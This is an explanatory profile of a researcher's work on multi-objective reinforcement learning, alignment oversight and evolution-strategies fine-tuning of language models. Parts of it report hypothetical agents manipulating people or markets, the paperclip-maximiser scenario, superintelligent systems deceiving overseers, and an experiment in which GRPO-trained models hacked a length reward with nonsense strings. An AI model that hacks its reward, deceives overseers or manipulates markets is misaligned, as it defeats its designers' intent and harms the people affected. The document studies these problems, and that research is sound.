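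This evidence doesn't rule out a single reward number. That number can depend on how hungry the animal is, and Silver and colleagues treat an agent's body as part of its environment. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did under evolution, but they think designing the separate rewards directly is more practical. The biology supports that view, since extra signals such as the taste of a nutrient give faster feedback than survival does.

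### Pebbles, paperclips and human review

Silver and colleagues suggest that even a trivial reward could produce general intelligence. Their example is an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. In their more ordinary example, software that trades a household's solar power might earn more by bluffing or manipulating the market, and a reward based only on cost and comfort would encourage it to do so.

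Separate rewards don't solve this on their own. An agent that maximises pebbles and shells is no safer than one that maximises only pebbles. Designers still have to make avoiding harm one of the objectives and give it enough weight. They could instead subtract a penalty for harm from a scalar reward, but a separate objective lets an overseer see how much harm the agent predicts and later change how much it counts.

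The reply therefore extends the review-and-adjust approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. After an incident or at a regular inspection, an overseer examines what the system did. If it made the wrong trade-off, the overseer can select another policy without retraining the system. If it misjudged the consequences, it needs more training. If its designers left out an objective, they have to change the model.

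When there is too much uncertainty about which trade-off people would want, the system should hand the decision to a human or shut down safely. The authors imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the parrot flies into the production line, the system may have to act at once and leave the review for later.

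The overseer in this scheme may be a human, another AGI or the system itself, though a system with faulty values is a poor judge of its own conduct. The authors concede that a superintelligent system might deceive human overseers or reason in ways that people can't follow. They still think it is better to attempt oversight than not to, and that separate objectives would make such a system more transparent. But they don't claim that their approach would guarantee control of a superhuman system, and they call for careful ethical consideration of research towards one. The reply contains no experiments, so its safety claims remain untested.

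### Utility functions for a single objective

Hayes is third of twelve authors on *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), which extends the same approach to problems with one objective. The paper proposes keeping the utility function separate from the reward even in these problems, so that the reward only records what happened. The agent can then learn policies for many utility functions at once.

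They describe a mining company that must choose between normal operations and risky exploration. If it extracts too little, it breaks its contracts, pays a penalty p, and suffers reputational damage h, which nobody can estimate well. The utility is u = dR − c(R)(p + h), where R is the amount extracted, d is the price per unit, and c(R) is 1 if the company breaks its contracts and 0 otherwise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that d = 1, p = 20 and the contracts require 80 units. Normal operations always yield 100 units, for a utility of 100. Exploration yields 200 or 40 units with equal chance, so its expected utility is ½ × 200 + ½ × (40 − 20 − h) = 110 − h/2. Exploration is better only if h is below 20. If the agent has learned both policies, the managers can judge whether h is that low, and the engineer doesn't have to guess h before training.

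The same method could produce policies for different attitudes to risk or different discount factors. It could also produce agents that stop when they have enough. With u = −|ω − R|, where R is the amount collected and ω is the amount desired, utility falls if the agent collects more than ω. Some AI safety researchers favour such agents because they have less reason to pursue a flawed reward to extremes. Hayes's dominance rules don't cover this utility function, since they apply only when more is never worse.

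Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear utility functions bring the usual complications of multi-objective RL and add another in training. Engineers often add small extra rewards to speed up learning, and under certain conditions these don't change which policy is best. With a nonlinear utility function they might, so designers may have to treat them as a separate objective. The paper proposes the method but doesn't test it.

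### Many values and many stakeholders

In the 2024 overview *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Hayes (the third author) and three colleagues apply vector rewards to pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that take account of different values and people. They organise the discussion around three aims set out by Taylor Sorensen and others: a system should balance several values, let users steer the balance, and consider everyone its decisions affect.

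Each value can become an objective. The overview describes a language model that other researchers trained to balance 19 objectives, including honesty, safety and verbosity. To allow steering, the system can learn many policies and switch between them. One agent watches how a person reacts and, if they seem displeased, apologises, revises its estimate of their preferences and selects a new policy. Storing many versions of a very large model may be impractical, so another team fine-tunes one copy for each objective and blends the copies' parameters in the proportions the user wants.

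For stakeholders, each person or group can have its own entry in the vector. The overview gives the generalised Gini welfare function as one way to combine them:

GGF(v) = w₁v₁↑ + w₂v₂↑ + … + w_d v_d↑

The arrows mean that the results are sorted from lowest to highest and the weights decrease, so the worst-off stakeholder counts most. Suppose one policy gives three people 9, 8 and 1, while another gives each of them 5. The unequal policy has the higher total, 18 against 15, but with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.9, while the equal one scores 5. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the unequal policy would win if they were equal.

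The authors also sketch a system that handles values and stakeholders together. Its objectives are values, each stakeholder has a personal utility function over them, and the Gini formula combines the stakeholders' utilities. They knew of no one who had built such a system.

They name two obstacles to building a system with several objectives. The first is that training it would require feedback from many kinds of people, and such data are scarce. They consider a dataset called PRISM a major step forward, but its content is all in English and its feedback comes from online workers. The second is that most multi-objective methods are efficient only for a few objectives, and most research considers two to four. One well-known psychological theory of human values would need ten, and a system with one objective for each stakeholder could need far more.

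### What Hayes wrote alone

Hayes's thesis is better evidence of his own views than papers with up to eighteen authors. In it, he accepts that scalar rewards suit many problems but advocates vector rewards for general use. He repeats the reply's arguments that a scalar reward is a special case of a vector reward and that preferences change. A footnote places AGI outside the scope of the thesis, so he doesn't discuss the paperclip argument there. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley presented the case to AI safety researchers on the Alignment Forum without him, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022).

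Hayes's ethical concern is about who makes the decision. An engineer who sets the weights may not share the preferences of the people who understand the problem, and Hayes warns that the resulting policy could have serious side effects. He would have a domain expert see the full range of outcomes and either state a utility function or choose from a set of policies. He lists trustworthy AI among his directions for future work.

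## What has he worked on since his doctorate?

After his doctorate, Hayes studied a program at Lawrence Livermore that uses reinforcement learning (RL) to search for mathematical formulas. At Cognizant he has mostly studied evolution strategies (ES), which train a language model through random changes. Other researchers have confirmed that ES leaves a model with a wider range of correct answers than RL does, but in their tests RL has usually done better when the model gets only one try.

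### Searching for formulas

At Livermore, besides the overview of pluralistic alignment, Hayes worked on *Deep Symbolic Optimization* (2025). The paper is about symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, and builds on a method that Petersen and others had proposed. Symbolic regression has to find the formula itself, whereas ordinary regression only adjusts the coefficients of a given one. A scientist can then read the formula and judge whether it makes sense.

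*New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes the search. A neural network writes a formula one symbol at a time, starting with the operation that comes last in the calculation. For example, the sequence ÷, sin, ×, c, x, log, y stands for sin(cx)/log(y). Before each choice, the network receives the symbols next to the empty place, which helps it write valid formulas. The program tests the finished formula on the data, turns the result into a single reward, and uses RL to make high-scoring formulas more likely in the next round. Scientists usually want a formula that is short as well as accurate, so this problem also involves a trade-off.

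### Training a model with random changes

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that developers first set by training it on text. They then fine-tune it for particular tasks, usually with reinforcement learning (RL). In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, the model writes several answers to a question and a program scores them. Developers then use calculus to work out how to change the parameters to make the better answers more likely.

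Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did without the calculus. Xin Qiu led the project, and the conference poster by Qiu and colleagues credits Qiu, Yulu Gan and Hayes with equal contributions. Their program repeats four steps:

1. **Perturb.** It makes N altered versions of the model, usually 30, by adding random noise to every parameter. Version n has the parameters θ + σεₙ, where θ is the current model, εₙ is the noise and σ sets its size (0.001 in most tests).
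2. **Score.** Each version answers the training questions and receives one reward, Rₙ. It always picks its most likely next word, so differences in reward come only from the noise in the parameters.
3. **Normalise.** The program subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, Zₙ, is positive for versions that did better than average and negative for the rest.
4. **Update.** It changes θ to θ + α(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N)/N, where α sets the size of the step.

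In an invented example, a model has one parameter and three versions, with noise of +1, 0 and −1 and rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The normalised rewards are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the weighted average is (1.22 + 0 + 1.22)/3 ≈ 0.82, and the parameter rises by 0.82α. The worst version contributes as much as the best because the update moves away from its noise.

Storing thirty sets of noise for billions of parameters would take a lot of memory, so the program keeps only the random number generator's seed for each version and recreates the noise when needed.

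The small population was the main surprise, because earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more versions for networks with at most a few million parameters. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) offers an explanation from a follow-up paper by some of Hayes's colleagues: only a few directions of change affect performance much, and many random changes point partly along them.

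### The Countdown test

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on 200 such problems and tested them on 2,000 others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the latest version of the paper. For RL, it shows the best of five baselines for each model.

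| Model | Before training | Best RL | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES beat RL every time, but the size of its lead depends on the quality of the RL implementation. In the first version of the paper, the best RL result for Qwen-2.5-3B was 32.5%. Better RL software later raised it to 43.8%, which cut ES's lead from 28 points to about 17. For the smallest model, RL reached at most 0.5% with the older software but nearly caught up with ES with the newer software.

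All methods scored the same number of answers in training, and ES used the same settings for every model. The paper reports a separate search for good settings in each RL experiment, but its appendix lists such searches only for the older programs and gives one fixed configuration for each of the newer ones. A well-tuned RL baseline might therefore do better.

Qiu and colleagues claim only that ES is competitive on standard mathematics benchmarks. On one of them, MATH500, three ES-trained versions of a model scored between 76.6% and 80.6%, and three RL-trained models scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. The researchers had no separate validation set and chose the ES versions partly by their benchmark scores, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

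### Short answers and reward hacking

Another experiment looked at how each method earns its reward. The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer briefly, using only two questions. One asked for 3 + 5. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. (The answer key says "No", although the premises imply yes.) The reward was

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|,

where y is the model's answer, s is the shortest acceptable answer and len counts characters. Any two characters would earn full marks on the penguin question. This makes reward hacking easy, meaning that a model can score highly in a way its designers didn't intend.

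The team then asked eight other simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and sampled 20 answers to each. They also measured the KL divergence, which shows how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. They treated a low divergence as a sign that the model had kept its earlier abilities.

Without any safeguard, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. This was visible in the answers but not in the reward, because nonsense of the right length scores perfectly. The usual remedy is to multiply the divergence by a weight β and subtract the result from the reward. A large enough β stopped the hacking, but someone has to find it by trial and error, the kind of hand-tuning Hayes criticised in the practical guide.

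ES had no such penalty and didn't hack the reward. The table shows the settings that reached an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The figures are means over four runs, with standard deviations. The team left out models that had hacked the reward.

| Training | Reward | KL divergence | Any hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
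| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, RL explores by choosing each word partly at random, so a long answer offers many chances to produce a symbol that happens to raise the reward, whereas ES draws its noise once for each version of the model. Second, ES maximises the average reward of a neighbourhood of models, E[R(θ + σε)]. A region where every model scores 0.7 therefore ranks above one where a single model scores 0.9 and its neighbours score 0.3.

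The second reason holds only if hacks are more fragile than honest solutions. That may be true of strings of symbols, but a robust hack would survive the averaging. The paper presents its broader account, in which noise in the parameters smooths out a jagged reward, as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. It also suggests that ES is less likely to remove a model's ethical guardrails, but two training questions about arithmetic and penguins are weak evidence for that.

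### Independent tests and forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley ran the ES code on two small models and four tasks in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026). GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. On Countdown, their ES result for Llama-3.2-1B was 15.2%, close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues report. But their GRPO result was 37.6%, more than twice the best RL figure in the original paper. They suggest that differences in GRPO software, settings or evaluation may explain the discrepancy.

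They also found that ES can damage older skills. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tested it throughout on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. Under ES, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 updates, while the HellaSwag score kept falling, to roughly 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 updates, ES had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO. This is stronger evidence about forgetting than the divergence on eight easy questions, though it comes from one model and one older skill.

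*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the cause of the earlier forgetting. The team found that most of the parameter changes hardly affect performance, and that a small share of larger changes accounts for the gains. With suitable training settings, their models largely kept their other abilities. They attribute the forgetting to overfitting on a small training set, and the Berkeley group had used only 200 examples.

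Hayes and his colleagues have also studied this problem. In *Overcoming forgetting in LLM fine-tuning with evolution strategies* (2026), led by Kajetan Schweighofer with Hayes as second author, they found that ES shifts a model's answers on the training task less than RL does.

Sources also disagree about the cost of ES. Cognizant AI Lab's *Inside the AI Lab* (2025) says the method reduces costs. But Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues say in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that plain ES becomes prohibitively expensive at scale because completely random changes make poor use of graphics processors. They propose changes with a simpler structure.

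### When the model gets many tries

Hayes is the first author of an August 2026 paper about models that can try a problem many times. In mathematics or programming, a user can often generate a hundred solutions and keep one that passes a check, so one good solution is enough and the average is a poor guide. The average was also a poor guide in the opposite case he studied for his doctorate, where a single bad outcome could be ruinous.

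In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

RL tends to make a model favor answers that already score well, so rarer correct ones can disappear. Hayes and colleagues compared ES and RL on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, ES typically matched RL when models had two tries at each problem and did better than RL when they had more. With enough tries, some RL-trained models did worse than the same models before training, which never happened with ES.

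For one model with 7 billion parameters, they counted the problems that it could solve only after training (gained) and only before training (lost):

| Benchmark | Gained, ES | Gained, RL | Lost, ES | Lost, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

Another team had trained and released the RL model in this comparison, so the two models differ in more than the algorithm. Independent results from Ba and colleagues make the finding more credible. After training on grade-school mathematics, their GRPO models did worse than the untrained ones at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons. ES improved the average at 1, 16 and 32 tries, although GRPO improved it more at 1 try.

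Other researchers have tackled the same narrowing with multi-objective RL, training a model to produce answers that cover a Pareto front. Hayes and colleagues say this improves pass@k but lowers accuracy on the first try.

Hayes has released the ES-trained model. Its Hugging Face page, *Qwen2.5-Math-7B-ES*, warns that training rewarded correct answers even when the reasoning was faulty, and that the model had no safety training.

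When users can't check which answer is correct, they can take a vote and accept the most common one. ES also overtook RL under voting as the number of answers grew. Voting fails if a model keeps making the same mistake, and for over a quarter of the problems that the RL model had lost, its answers were nearly all the same.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), led by Elliot Meyerson, also uses voting. Hayes is sixth of its nine authors. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. According to Cognizant AI Lab, researchers at Apple had found that leading models failed beyond eight disks, which take only 255 moves. The Cognizant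 system, MAKER, split the puzzle into tiny steps, gave them to separate agents, checked the results locally and finished without an error.

Checking each step matters in a puzzle of a million moves, because a model that gets 999 of every 1,000 moves right would make about a thousand mistakes. If the model made three independent attempts at each move and the majority answer was used, about three moves in the whole puzzle would be wrong. With five attempts, the chance of even one wrong move would be about 1%. These figures use a simplified voting rule and assume that the attempts don't share the same mistakes.

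The main objection is that the researchers supplied the method for splitting the task. The Towers of Hanoi has a short, well-known rule that gives the next move, so no agent had to plan ahead. In a long engineering or research project, much of the difficulty is working out the steps.
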